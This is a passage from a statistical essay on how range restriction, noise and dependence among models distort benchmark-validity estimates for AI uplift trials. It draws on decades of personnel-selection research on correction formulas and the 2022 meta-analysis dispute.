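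*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives an example from 34 models. It is an unreviewed preprint by a single author at ZEHEN Labs, and developers reported most of the scores for their own models. The five models best at coding spanned 1.3 points, or six or seven problems, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The same five spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

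Suppose researchers ran uplift trials on five models whose SWE-bench scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Across Amin's full list the standard deviation is about 17 points, which makes U about 34. The Case II correction would turn a correlation of 0.10 among the five into 0.96. If a model solved one or two more problems, the order of the five could change, and so could the sign of the correlation. A correlation of −0.10 would be corrected to about −0.96.

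But the contrast between 1.3 and 9.1 points exaggerates the saturation. Amin picked the five models for their high SWE-bench scores, which would narrow their range on that test even if scores were far from the ceiling. The GPQA figure also depends on which models are included. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6 on SWE-bench, only 1.3 points below Claude Opus 4.5, but 74.1 on GPQA. Any group that includes Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spans about 20 points on GPQA.

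SWE-bench had not reached a hard limit either. The leading scores in that group were around 81, and Claude Opus 4.7, released after Amin's cut-off in March 2026, scored 87.6. Some of the bunching may have come from competitors reaching a similar level at about the same time.

Saturation is common. Akhtar and colleagues, cited by Amin, studied 60 benchmarks and found it in nearly half of them, more often in older ones. Epoch AI reported in June 2025 that models scored close to the maximum on most public benchmarks used to assess biological risk. Of the three that developers used most, only the VCT still had room for higher scores, and it still did when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview.

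Researchers can check for saturation by giving the same anchors a harder test of the same skill. If the scores spread out, the first test was too easy to separate them. The remedy is to use the harder test as the proxy, since no formula can recover differences that the first test didn't record. An index built from many benchmarks also helps, as long as some remain hard for the best models.

A saturated test may still be useful for assessing weak models. If every anchor scores near the maximum, the test can show that a new model is well below them, but the anchors provide no usable slope for estimating how far uplift falls with the score.

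### What the psychometric studies found

Psychologists have tested the corrections by hiding the outcomes of low scorers in complete data and checking how well a formula recovers the full correlation. *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range* (Greener and Osburn, 1979) found that Case II was very sensitive to moderate curvature but quite robust to substantial differences in scatter. When the full correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, correcting always made the estimate more accurate. Between 0.30 and 0.55 it usually did, and between 0.10 and 0.25 the corrected estimate was no more accurate than the uncorrected one. The correction therefore helps least with weak proxies, and an analyst doesn't know in advance whether a proxy is weak.

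The direction of the error depends on the shape of the relationship. As Dunbar and Linn recount, Greener and Osburn found that Case II estimates were too low when the slope was flatter at extreme scores than in the middle, and the error grew with stricter selection. Their second study, in 1980, simulated data with less scatter at the extremes, and the estimates were mostly too high once selection had removed more than half the cases.

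Dunbar (1982), in *Corrections for Sample Selection Bias*, simulated both problems together, with selection on a third variable. The table shows his average errors applied to an actual correlation of 0.50, for samples that kept only the top 10%. Case III uses the third variable, which Case II ignores.

| Relationship at extreme scores | Case III | Case II |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal scatter | 0.50 | 0.38 |
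| Flatter slope | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Less scatter | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Flatter slope and less scatter | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Curvature caused larger errors than unequal scatter, and when both were present, even the right formula gave too low a result. Dunbar and Linn conclude that corrections in personnel testing are more likely to be too low than too high, but this depends on slopes being flatter at the extremes. Dunbar also found that corrections were too high when the slope was steeper there, as it would be for anchors just below a steep rise in uplift.

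Gross and Fleischman included that shape in their study. They used test scores from 913 schoolchildren to build six sets of real data, all with curvature, unequal scatter or both, and applied five selection rules to each. When selection depended at least partly on a second test, errors were reasonably small only if at least 80% of the children remained. With 70% remaining, some errors reached 37%. Correcting was still better than not correcting in five of the six sets.

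In the sixth, the slope rose sharply with the score and the scatter shrank. The corrected correlations were generally far too high, and the uncorrected ones were closer to the true values in nearly every comparison. The slope also rises in the lower half of the uplift curve, but the scatter there would probably grow with the score. Gross and Fleischman advise against correcting without some prior knowledge of the shape, which nobody has for uplift.

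*Have Standard Formulas Correcting Correlations for Range Restriction been Adequately Tested?* used a representative sample of 1,208 people and found that even minor irregularities in the score distributions distorted the corrections. Scores from a list of AI models are unlikely to be distributed more regularly, since the list includes several sizes of the same model and clusters of similar releases.

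### Fitting an S-curve instead of a line

If success follows an S-curve, an analyst can fit the curve directly with logistic regression, which estimates how quickly the log-odds of success rise with the proxy score. In the example, the log-odds rise by 1/3 for every point, wherever the anchors are. Choosing models on the proxy doesn't change that coefficient, just as it doesn't change the slope of a straight line.

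Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues tested this in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*, with data on 84,808 US Air Force enlistees. They used a 25-question mathematics test to predict whether an enlistee's final training grade would be in the top half. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people and fitted a curve to each, then repeated the analysis without anyone who had scored below the median on the test. On average, the predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by about 3 percentage points for the full samples and about 5 points for the restricted samples.

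This was a much easier problem than uplift. About half of each sample, roughly 500 people, remained. The relationship was also weak, so the curve hardly bent. Raju and colleagues estimated that the chance of success rose gradually from about 12% for one correct answer to 82% for a perfect score.

A narrow range still makes the logistic coefficient less precise, and the loss is greatest at the floor or ceiling, where nearly all participants have the same result. Suppose ten models each have 25 participants, and chance is the only source of scatter. If the models' scores lie between 146.5 and 153.5, the coefficient of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.07. If they lie between 136.5 and 143.5, the standard error is about 0.18, more than half the size of the coefficient. Differences between models that the proxy doesn't capture would increase both standard errors.

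Standard logistic regression also assumes that success falls to zero for weak models and rises to 100% for strong ones. In an uplift trial, participants can still use the internet, so the floor should be roughly the control group's success rate. The ceiling is unknown. A more realistic curve has four parameters (floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness), but anchors on one part of the curve provide little information about the other parts.

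### What a few anchors can reveal about the shape

Ten strong models can't show whether the relationship is curved. Between 146.5 and 153.5, the example curve stays within about one percentage point of a straight line, while the outcomes scatter by 20 points. Dunbar and Linn sensibly recommend looking at scatterplots before correcting for range restriction, but a plot of these anchors would look straight and show nothing about weaker models.

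Even a wide range might not be enough to reveal the curve with so few models. If ten models were spread from 135 to 165, the best straight line would typically miss the curve by about 9 points, less than half the scatter. A test for curvature would fail to detect it more than half the time. Larger trials would help by reducing the part of the scatter that comes from chance.

The level of the outcomes is more informative. If the treatment groups do no better than the controls, the anchors are probably on the floor, and a line fitted to them is little use for predicting how much stronger models would help. If nearly everyone succeeds, the anchors are near the ceiling, and the line will probably overestimate how much weaker models help. Success rates well between these extremes suggest that the anchors are on the steep part of the curve, where correcting for a population of mostly weaker models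 is likely to overstate validity.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with models did no better than those without on the full sequence of core tasks, which looks like a floor effect. The same models may have helped more on easier tasks. Reporting results task by task, from easiest to hardest, would show where uplift begins for those models, but not how uplift changes with the proxy score, because the trial has no separate result for each model.

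## How uncertain a corrected correlation is with few anchors

Even when all three conditions for Case II hold, a corrected correlation can be far from the true value because it comes from only a few trials. At best, Case II removes bias. It combines the anchors' correlation with the restriction ratio, which carries no information about uplift, so the corrected correlation contains no more evidence than the uncorrected one.

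### An interval for the corrected correlation

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of samples. For a corrected correlation, Carretta and Ree recommend calculating the interval for the uncorrected correlation and then correcting its two ends.

The usual method for the first step is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation scale so that sampling error is about the same size everywhere on it:

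z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. In the running example, the correlation among the anchors is 0.37, so z is 0.388. With ten models the standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for z (±1.96 standard errors) is −0.352 to 1.129, which converts back to correlations of −0.34 to 0.81. Correcting both ends with Case II at u = 0.3 widens the interval to −0.77 to 0.98.

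| Models | Interval for the uncorrected 0.37 | Interval for the corrected 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.76 to 0.94 | −0.97 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.34 to 0.81 | −0.77 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.01 to 0.64 | 0.04 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.54 to 0.90 |

With five models, the confidence interval is so wide that it excludes almost no correlations. With three, as in the Claude example, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. Because the Case II correction never changes a correlation's sign, the corrected interval includes zero whenever the uncorrected one does. At r = 0.37, it takes 29 separate trials to exclude zero.

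By comparison, ten models drawn from the full range with an observed correlation of 0.80 would give an interval from 0.34 to 0.95. The corrected estimate is also 0.80 but much less certain.

A common mistake is to apply the standard confidence interval formula to the corrected correlation. Carretta and Ree describe a hypothetical study of 36 firefighters in which fitness correlates at −0.33 with injuries, or −0.50 after correction. Treating −0.50 as an ordinary correlation gives an interval from −0.21 to −0.71, which looks like solid evidence. Calculating the interval for −0.33 and then correcting its endpoints gives a range from almost exactly zero to −0.77.

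Even the better method is approximate. Fisher's formula assumes that scores and outcomes are normally distributed, which is unlikely for models picked from the top of a list. Fisher's z also tends to be slightly too large in small samples. *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* gives Hotelling's adjustment for this, which would lower the corrected estimate from 0.80 to 0.76 with ten models and to 0.69 with five. Carretta and Ree add that the usual standard error is somewhat too small in a restricted sample, though often only slightly, and that there is no accepted adjustment for it.

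The method also treats u as known. This is reasonable if the reference population is a fixed list of models with published scores, since u is then calculated rather than estimated. If the scores later changed and u became 0.25 or 0.35, the corrected correlation would be 0.85 or 0.75. With ten models, that change is small compared with the sampling error. Disagreement about which models belong on the list can matter much more, and the interval doesn't account for it.

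### How the correction magnifies error

The derivative of the Case II formula shows how much a small error in r changes the corrected correlation:

dρ/dr = U / [1 + r²(U² − 1)]^(3/2)

When r is zero, the denominator is 1 and the derivative is U, so with u = 0.3 the correction multiplies a small error in r by 3.3. This factor falls to 2.0 at r = 0.2, 0.9 at r = 0.37 and 0.3 at r = 0.6.

Case II multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by U. Near zero, that ratio is almost the same as the correlation, so the correction multiplies small correlations by about U. Larger ones level off below 1 when corrected. With u = 0.3, the correction raises correlations of 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.16 and 0.45, and correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.96 and 0.98.

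This is a problem for anchor studies, because a very narrow range produces both a large U and a correlation near zero. At high correlations the derivative is small, so the error looks smaller on the correlation scale, but precision hasn't improved because the error in the signal-to-noise ratio is still U times as large.

The delta method gives an approximate standard error for the corrected correlation by multiplying the derivative by the standard error of r. It works well in large samples but can mislead badly in small ones. For ten models and r = 0.37, the standard error is about 0.29 for r and about 0.26 for the corrected correlation. An interval of two standard errors either side of the corrected value, 0.80, would run from about 0.3 to 1.3. Its upper end is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1, and it excludes zero even though the same kind of interval around the uncorrected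 r includes it.

Bobko and Rieck (1980), in *Large sample estimators for standard errors of functions of correlation coefficients*, derived a standard error of this kind and showed that in very large samples a significance test on the corrected correlation is more powerful than one on the uncorrected correlation. With ten anchors, a developer shouldn't rely on this result, because the corrected test produces too many false positives. Dividing the corrected correlation by its delta-method standard error gives 3.1, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, while the same calculation for the uncorrected correlation gives 1.3. But if the proxy were unrelated to the outcomes, and scores and outcomes were normally distributed, the corrected ratio would exceed the threshold in about 39% of such studies instead of the intended 5%.

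The choice of test can decide whether a benchmark appears valid. Theron (1999), in *Psychometric implications of corrections for attenuation and restriction of range for selection*, found that corrections sometimes change whether a validity coefficient is significant, but gave no unqualified answer on whether to correct the coefficient or its standard error. For small anchor sets, testing the uncorrected correlation is safer, because a proxy with no validity in the reference population also has none among directly selected anchors.

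### Standard errors and bootstraps in published simulations

Psychologists have checked these methods by simulation, nearly always with far more people than there are anchor models. In *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection*, Allen and Dunbar trace the first large-sample standard error for Case II to Kelley in 1923. They extend the approach to selection on a third variable and compare the resulting standard errors with the actual spread of corrected correlations in simulated data, using samples of 50, 100 and 500 and keeping about 10%, 50% or 90% of the original cases.

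The formulas were accurate with 500 cases but less so with 50, particularly when only 10% of cases remained. One set of simulations used 100 cases and a true correlation of 0.25. Under the strictest selection, the estimated standard errors were 0.22 to 0.23, while the corrected correlations had an actual standard deviation of 0.18. Under milder selection, that standard deviation was only 0.09 to 0.10. The estimated standard error under the strictest selection was therefore nearly as large as the correlation, even with ten times as many cases as a plausible anchor set.

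Duan and Dunlap (1997), in *The Accuracy of Different Methods for Estimating the Standard Error of Correlations*, found that Bobko and Rieck's standard error was the most accurate of the existing ones. They also found that corrected correlations were closer to the true values than uncorrected ones, but became less accurate as selection became stricter. A correction can greatly reduce the average error and still leave any single estimate unreliable.

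Alternatively, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which draws many samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, computes the corrected correlation in each, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. *Direct Selection*, an online textbook chapter, prefers this method when the raw data are available. In simulations with four differently shaped distributions, *A Bootstrap Confidence Interval Based on a Correlation Corrected for Range Restriction* found the intervals accurate overall and the method reliable, especially for samples above 50. The intervals were erratic when the sample was small and the true correlation was 0.1. Kennet-Cohen, Kleper and Turvall (2020) later proposed an analytic interval for indirect selection and tested it on normal and nonnormal data.

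Bootstrapping is unreliable with only five anchor models. About one bootstrap sample in ten would contain no more than two different models, and two models with different scores and outcomes always give a correlation of 1 or −1. The bootstrap avoids some assumptions about distributions, but it can only resample the models that researchers tested.

### Models that are not independent

Fisher's formula assumes that each model is independent evidence, but models from one laboratory often share training data, methods and code. If one is more helpful than its benchmark score predicts, the laboratory's other models probably are too.

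*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. This is a problem for anchor studies, which use the most accurate models available.

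Some pairs of models were near-duplicates. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B with vision gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Removing models that share a developer would not have eliminated this second duplication.

Shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence about uplift. The interval depends on whether models deviate in the same direction from the line relating the proxy to uplift, and nobody has enough trials to measure that. But a model's wrong answers may lead its users to take wrong steps, so completely independent deviations are implausible.

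Similarity among models from the same laboratory can greatly reduce the effective number of anchors. For groups of equal size, a common approximation divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1) × c_x × c_e, where m is the number of models per laboratory, c_x is the correlation between the proxy scores of models from the same laboratory, and c_e is the correlation between their deviations from the line. If six laboratories supply five models each and both correlations are 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 30 models count as about 15. The interval for the corrected correlation is then −0.51 to 0.97, compared with 0.04 to 0.94 for 30 independent models.

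It is easy to put the wrong correlation into such a calculation. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied variants that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model. The variants' results correlated at 0.90 across individual questions from two benchmarks. For the average of the two benchmark scores, the correlation was 0.46 when they resampled questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one benchmark. They were studying what happens when a developer tests many variants privately and publishes the best. In their scenarios, 27 related variants inflated the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Those numbers don't apply to validity coefficients, but they show how much the effective count depends on assumptions.

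A practical check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one model family at a time. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which examines translated benchmarks as proxies for native-language ones, did this with 29 models from 17 families. It refit each of its seven comparisons 17 times, and every refit kept at least 25 models. This check shows whether one family drives a result, but it doesn't widen the interval to allow for dependence among the remaining models. It isn't possible for uplift, because the three named models with comparable results are all Claude models.

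Related models can still add information. Several sizes of one model could cover a wide range of proxy scores, and comparing them would cancel out whatever they have in common.

### Noise in each trial

The trial results are uncertain too, as the wide interval around Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate shows. Adding more models reduces the uncertainty in the correlation but not in any single model's result.

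In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.27 and an outcome reliability of 0.54, correcting for noise and range recovers the estimate of 0.80, but the interval is wider than it would be with noise-free trials. With 30 models, it runs from −0.42 to 0.97, compared with 0.04 to 0.94 without noise. With ten models, the upper end exceeds 1 after the correction for noise alone.

These intervals treat the reliability as known, although analysts estimate it too. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error that accounts for this uncertainty. If an analyst overestimates the reliability by 10%, the correlation corrected for noise comes out about 5% too low. That error is tolerable when the reliability comes from a large sample, but it could be many times larger when the reliability comes from a few trials.

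Comparing all the models with one control group also makes their uplift estimates dependent, because if the controls happen to do badly, every model appears to provide more uplift. This doesn't affect the correlation when uplift is a simple difference, since every outcome moves by the same amount. But when the models are tested in separate trials with separate control groups, chance differences between the controls add to the scatter.

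### Noise in the proxy

A narrow range also makes the proxy less reliable, as in the Case IV example. *Direct Selection* gives the same formula for anchors chosen on the proxy:

restricted reliability = 1 − (1 − R) / u²

where R is the reliability in the reference population. If R is 0.98, noise makes up 2% of the variance in scores. With u = 0.3, the anchors have only 9% of the original variance. The noise is still 2% of the original, so it now makes up 22% of the variance among the anchors, and the reliability falls to 0.78. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 would fall to 0.44.

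The formula assumes that the noise is as large among the anchors as elsewhere. This assumption is only approximately true if researchers selected models on the same scores, because some of those models qualified only because of a lucky run. At R = 0.90 and u = 0.3, the formula gives a negative reliability, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs or assumptions is wrong.

The real differences between neighbouring models on public leaderboards can be small. Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, even before any allowance for hidden variants.

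Case II needs no separate correction for this noise, but the noise partly determines the order of the anchors, so rerunning the benchmark could change the correlation.

Unlike trial noise, this problem is easy to reduce. If all the noise came from random variation between runs, averaging four runs would cut its variance to a quarter and raise the anchors' reliability from 0.78 to about 0.93. Developers would then have to average four runs for new models too, because that average is the proxy they validated. Repeated runs can't remove noise from the choice of questions, so reducing that noise requires more questions. In an index, the smallest benchmark may be the best place to add them. In Yang and Chen's two-benchmark average, the smaller benchmark supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the sampling variance.

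## How the corrections have fared in personnel selection

Psychologists have been correcting hiring studies for range restriction for decades, with far more data than anyone is likely to have on AI uplift. In tests where the correct value was known, the formulas usually improved the estimate but often left a sizable error. Larger errors may have come from the numbers researchers put into the formulas. Many didn't know the restriction ratio in their own studies and borrowed one from elsewhere. Psychologists have argued since 2022 about how much this inflated the results.

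### Tests against known answers

The cleanest test of a correction formula is to take complete data, hide the low scorers' outcomes, and check whether the formula recovers the correlation in the full data. The wartime pilot experiment allowed this test, but only about 135 men were left after selection. *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas* (Held and Foley) used test scores from so many Navy applicants that even the top tenth contained more than 14,000 people.

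Few of these applicants attended the mechanical schools that interested Held and Foley, so they used scores on a mechanical comprehension test in place of school grades. The predictors were two composite scores that the Navy used to choose recruits for those schools. One combined verbal and arithmetic tests, and the other combined mathematics with knowledge of cars and workshops. In the full group, one composite correlated with the mechanical test at about 0.75 and the other at about 0.69. Held and Foley then simulated selection at nine levels of strictness, from keeping the top 90% to keeping the top 10%.

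Every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one. The remaining error depended on how the selection worked:

| Selection on | Correcting for one variable at a time | Correcting for several variables together |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal and arithmetic composite | Too high, and much more so under strict selection | Fairly accurate |
| Mathematics and workshop composite | Accurate down to the top 30% | About the same |
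| Both composites | Much too low at most levels | Too high under strict selection |

In the first row, applicants' verbal and arithmetic scores bunched towards the top of the scale, so strict selection left very little spread, and the slope was steeper among the selected applicants than in the full group. In the second row, the slope flattened and the scatter shrank as selection tightened, and the two errors cancelled, as Gross had shown they could. An analyst who saw only the selected applicants could not have known which case applied.

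The third row is the most relevant to uplift trials, because Hong and colleagues also chose their models on several benchmarks. Correcting for one benchmark at a time would probably still underestimate each one's validity, and could hide which benchmark is better. When selection was strict and involved the verbal composite, single-variable corrections made the gap between the two composites look much smaller than it was.

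This was still a favourable test of the corrections, because the outcome was another paper test from the same battery and correlated more strongly with the predictors than job performance usually does.

Linn, Harnisch and Dunbar (1981), in *Corrections for range restriction*, checked the formulas without complete data. Across more than 700 validity studies, tests predicted much better where scores varied more, as the attenuation formula implies. A correction that removed the whole effect of range restriction should eliminate this pattern. Case II only weakened it. A correction that assumed selection on an unknown third variable, with plausible correlations with the test and the outcome, weakened it further. Linn and colleagues concluded that the usual correction is better than none but still tends to give estimates that are too low, and they encouraged researchers to use corrections more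 often.

Their check has a weakness because the test may really predict better in organisations whose people vary more, in which case part of the pattern should survive even a perfect correction.

Novick and Thayer (1969), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas*, had reached a harsher verdict. They found the corrections unsatisfactory even for moderate selection. Dropping the assumption of equal scatter did not help in their first attempts, and they thought it more promising to transform the variables, especially the outcome, until the relationship was straight. (Putting success rates on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, is a transformation of this kind.)

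The two verdicts are compatible, because a corrected value can be closer to the truth than the raw one and still be too inaccurate to use. Greener and Osburn's results are consistent with this, since correcting always improved the estimate for strong correlations but not for weak ones.

### The claim that validity was 25% too low

By the 1990s, psychologists had largely moved from correcting single studies to meta-analysis, which pools the results of many. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of these meta-analyses that became the standard reference on hiring methods. They estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51.

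Hunter and colleagues argued in 2006 that estimates of this kind were too low. Nearly all hiring studies involve indirect selection, but researchers had used Case II to correct them. Those researchers knew this corrected too little but seem to have assumed the shortfall was modest, perhaps 5%. Simulations had not exposed the problem because every published one had simulated direct selection. When Hunter and colleagues applied Case IV to the US Employment Service's data on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), they estimated that earlier work had understated the validity of general mental ability by about 25%.

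The calculation started from an average restriction ratio of 0.67. Allowing for error in the test, which had a reliability of 0.81, gave a ratio of 0.56 for true ability. Both ratios imply severe restriction, and the second depends on the first.

The GATB database had no scores for applicants, so in 1983 Hunter pooled the employees from all the studies and used their standard deviation in place of the applicants' to calculate the 0.67 ratio.

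### Restriction ratios from the wrong studies

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) accepted the correction formulas but disputed the range restriction ratios used in them. They argued that meta-analysts had systematically overcorrected, and admitted to having used and taught the same methods themselves.

Their argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent validity studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and measure their performance at about the same time. Only predictive studies normally provide the applicants' standard deviation, which is needed to calculate a restriction ratio. Yet about 80% of the studies in a typical meta-analysis are concurrent, and meta-analysts applied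 the average ratio from the predictive studies to all of them.

In a concurrent study, the employer hired people before anyone gave them the new test. The range of scores is narrower only to the extent that the test correlates with whatever the employer did use. If selection on another variable, z, leaves a fraction u_z of that variable's standard deviation, the restriction ratio of the test is

u_x = √[1 − r_xz² (1 − u_z²)]

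where r_xz is the correlation between z and the test among applicants. Suppose an employer hires the top 30% of applicants on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with ability. Then u_z is 0.515 and u_x is 0.90. Even if the employer took only the single best interviewee each time, u_x could not fall below √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87. Sackett and colleagues searched for correlations between different hiring methods and found none much above 0.5. They concluded that correcting a concurrent study should usually raise its validity by less than 10%.

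A simplified example shows how the overcorrection arises. Suppose the true validity is 0.40 everywhere. Of 100 studies, 20 are predictive with a U of 1.61, and 80 are concurrent with a restriction ratio of 0.95. If the attenuation formula holds for both kinds, the average correlation is 0.26 in the predictive studies, 0.38 in the concurrent ones, and 0.36 overall. Correcting this overall average with a U of 1.61 gives 0.53. The uncorrected 0.36 is much closer to 0.40, and correcting only the predictive studies gives 0.39.

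A European meta-analysis by Salgado and colleagues also used a borrowed ratio. It covered 120 studies of cognitive ability tests, found restriction ratios for 20 of them and applied their average U of 1.61 to all 120. Together with a correction for noisy performance measures, this raised the validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. A smaller borrowed ratio did less harm in a meta-analysis of integrity tests, which took a U of 1.23 from 79 studies, applied it to 655 and raised the validity from 0.29 to only 0.34.

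Some of the ratios were doubtful even for the studies they came from. If a firm says that it hires half its applicants, a formula turns this into a restriction ratio of 0.6, but that figure is right only if the firm selects on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues compared this method with real data from 174 American colleges. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 for SAT scores. The actual U was 1.2, because colleges also consider other things. More than half of the studies behind Salgado's average contributed ratios inferred this way.

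Other researchers assumed a hiring rate. In one meta-analysis of interviews, they assumed that every employer in the concurrent studies had hired only 5% of applicants, although the predictive studies in the same analysis implied a rate of around 50%.

The GATB ratio of 0.67 looked wrong too. It used employees pooled across all jobs, who resemble the national workforce, in place of the applicants for each job. Applicant pools are on average about 10% less varied than that workforce, so allowing for the difference would raise the ratio only to 0.74. A later set of 264 comparable GATB studies gave 0.94. Indirect selection could hardly have produced a ratio of 0.67. With a test reliability of 0.81, employers would have needed a hiring method that correlated at 0.82 or more with the ability behind the test, even if each had hired only its top-ranked candidate.

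The choice of ratio matters more here than the choice of formula. Sackett and colleagues' own estimate for cognitive ability, 0.31, includes a correction for noise in the performance ratings but none for range. Starting from that figure and the GATB reliability of 0.81, the formulas give:

| Restriction ratio | Case II | Case IV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Choosing Case IV over Case II adds 0.12 to the corrected validity with the earlier ratio but only 0.01 with the later one, where the question that Hunter and colleagues raised hardly matters.

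### What the new estimates changed

Sackett and colleagues lowered the validity estimates for most hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20, largely by leaving out corrections they saw no sound basis for. The estimate for cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, fell only from 0.51 to 0.42, and they became the highest-ranked method.

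Such changes can affect who gets hired. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much validity a set of six hiring methods would lose without the ability test. The combined validity falls from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Ability tests also show the largest average difference between Black and white applicants of any common method, so an employer who trusts the new figures has a much stronger reason to drop the test.

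Validities also varied widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% ran from 0.18 to 0.66. Biographical questionnaires scored with a key derived from data had a slightly lower average, 0.38, but their middle 80% started higher, at 0.26. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the questionnaires for that reason.

A separate problem was that the 1998 estimate for cognitive ability came entirely from studies that were at least 50 years old by the time of the dispute. Griebie and colleagues, whose results appear in the follow-up article, pooled 113 studies from the 21st century and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.23 after correcting for noise and range. They suspect that jobs changed, with less manufacturing and more teamwork. A range correction can't account for a relationship that has changed since the original studies. AI developers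 could face the same problem much sooner, because models and the ways people use them change from year to year.

### The replies

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues say the most common reaction was that their point seemed obvious once made. One journal reviewer asked why they hadn't published it 40 years earlier. Practitioners were relieved, because they had never been able to reproduce the high published validities in their own studies. Their experience is weak evidence, since a firm that studies its own employees and makes no correction should expect a lower figure anyway.

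In 2023, Oh, Le and Roth published a critique that set out conditions under which range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this could happen, but calculated that it requires both a correlation above about 0.70 between the test and the original hiring method and an employer who hires at most 10% of applicants. They thought it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

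*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects to a single rule for all concurrent studies. It notes that restriction ratios average around 0.90 for personality tests but around 0.70 for ability tests. The 0.70 figure would count strongly against Sackett and colleagues if it came from concurrent studies, but nobody knows the applicants' spread in those studies.

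Oh and colleagues' better evidence is that older meta-analyses found about the same raw validity in predictive and concurrent studies. If predictive studies had much more restriction, their raw correlations should be clearly lower, as in the example above (0.26 against 0.38). They conclude that nobody has shown that the two designs differ in range restriction. This objection is serious but not decisive, because the designs also differ in other ways. For instance, applicants have more reason than employees to try hard on a test, and if that raises validity, it could hide the effect of a narrower range.

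They also disagreed about what to do when the applicants' standard deviation is unknown. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction and telling the client that the figure is probably too low, which they call the principle of conservative estimation. Oh and colleagues would take the standard deviation from national data on applicants and reduce it by a typical amount, such as the 10% found for ability tests. They say even a ratio of 0.90 is too low to ignore. Correcting for it would raise a validity of 0.31 to 0.34 under Case II, or to 0.36 under Case IV with a reliability of 0.81. Both increases are small compared with the drop from 0.51 to 0.31.

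Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that employers select on ability even when they don't test it, because education and interviews both reflect it and people tend to move towards jobs that suit their abilities. That movement mostly happens before anyone applies, so it also narrows the range of ability among applicants and doesn't make employees much less varied than applicants. Education and interviews are part of selection, and together they could correlate with ability more strongly than either does alone.

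The comparison is uneven, as Kulikowski also pointed out, because the 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the 0.31 covers all jobs. In the table above, using the old ratio of 0.67 with Case II raises 0.31 to only 0.44, so the ratio explains roughly two thirds of the difference. Something else, such as the mix of jobs, must explain the rest.

In the most sceptical reply, *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen (2023) advised against relying on corrected validities at all. He wrote that American courts tend to see the corrections as a way to reach whatever validity the analyst wants. He also questioned who counts as an applicant. The term could mean everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied or only those whom the employer seriously considered, and each definition gives a different correction.

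Schoen also objects that corrected validities describe a world without error. That objection fits corrections for noise better than corrections for range, because the applicants an employer turned away are real people, and the employer needs to know how well the test works on people like them. Using the raw correlation also means choosing a population, usually the wrong one, because it describes only the people who were hired.

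### How much of this carries over to AI

Sackett and colleagues' main reason for not correcting is that indirect selection barely narrows the range. This is much less likely to be true of AI models. Different hiring methods correlate at 0.5 or less, whereas the median rank correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's database was 0.73. If the formula above holds for models, choosing the top 10% on one benchmark gives a restriction ratio of about 0.75 on a second benchmark that correlates with the first at 0.73. For two hiring methods with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be 0.89.

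The hiring case most similar to an anchor study is one that Sackett and colleagues treat as an exception. When a firm replaces one vendor's ability test with another's and tries the new test on its current staff, range restriction can be severe because the two tests measure nearly the same thing. Researchers would face the same problem if they chose anchors by their scores on one virology benchmark and then used those anchors to validate a newer benchmark.

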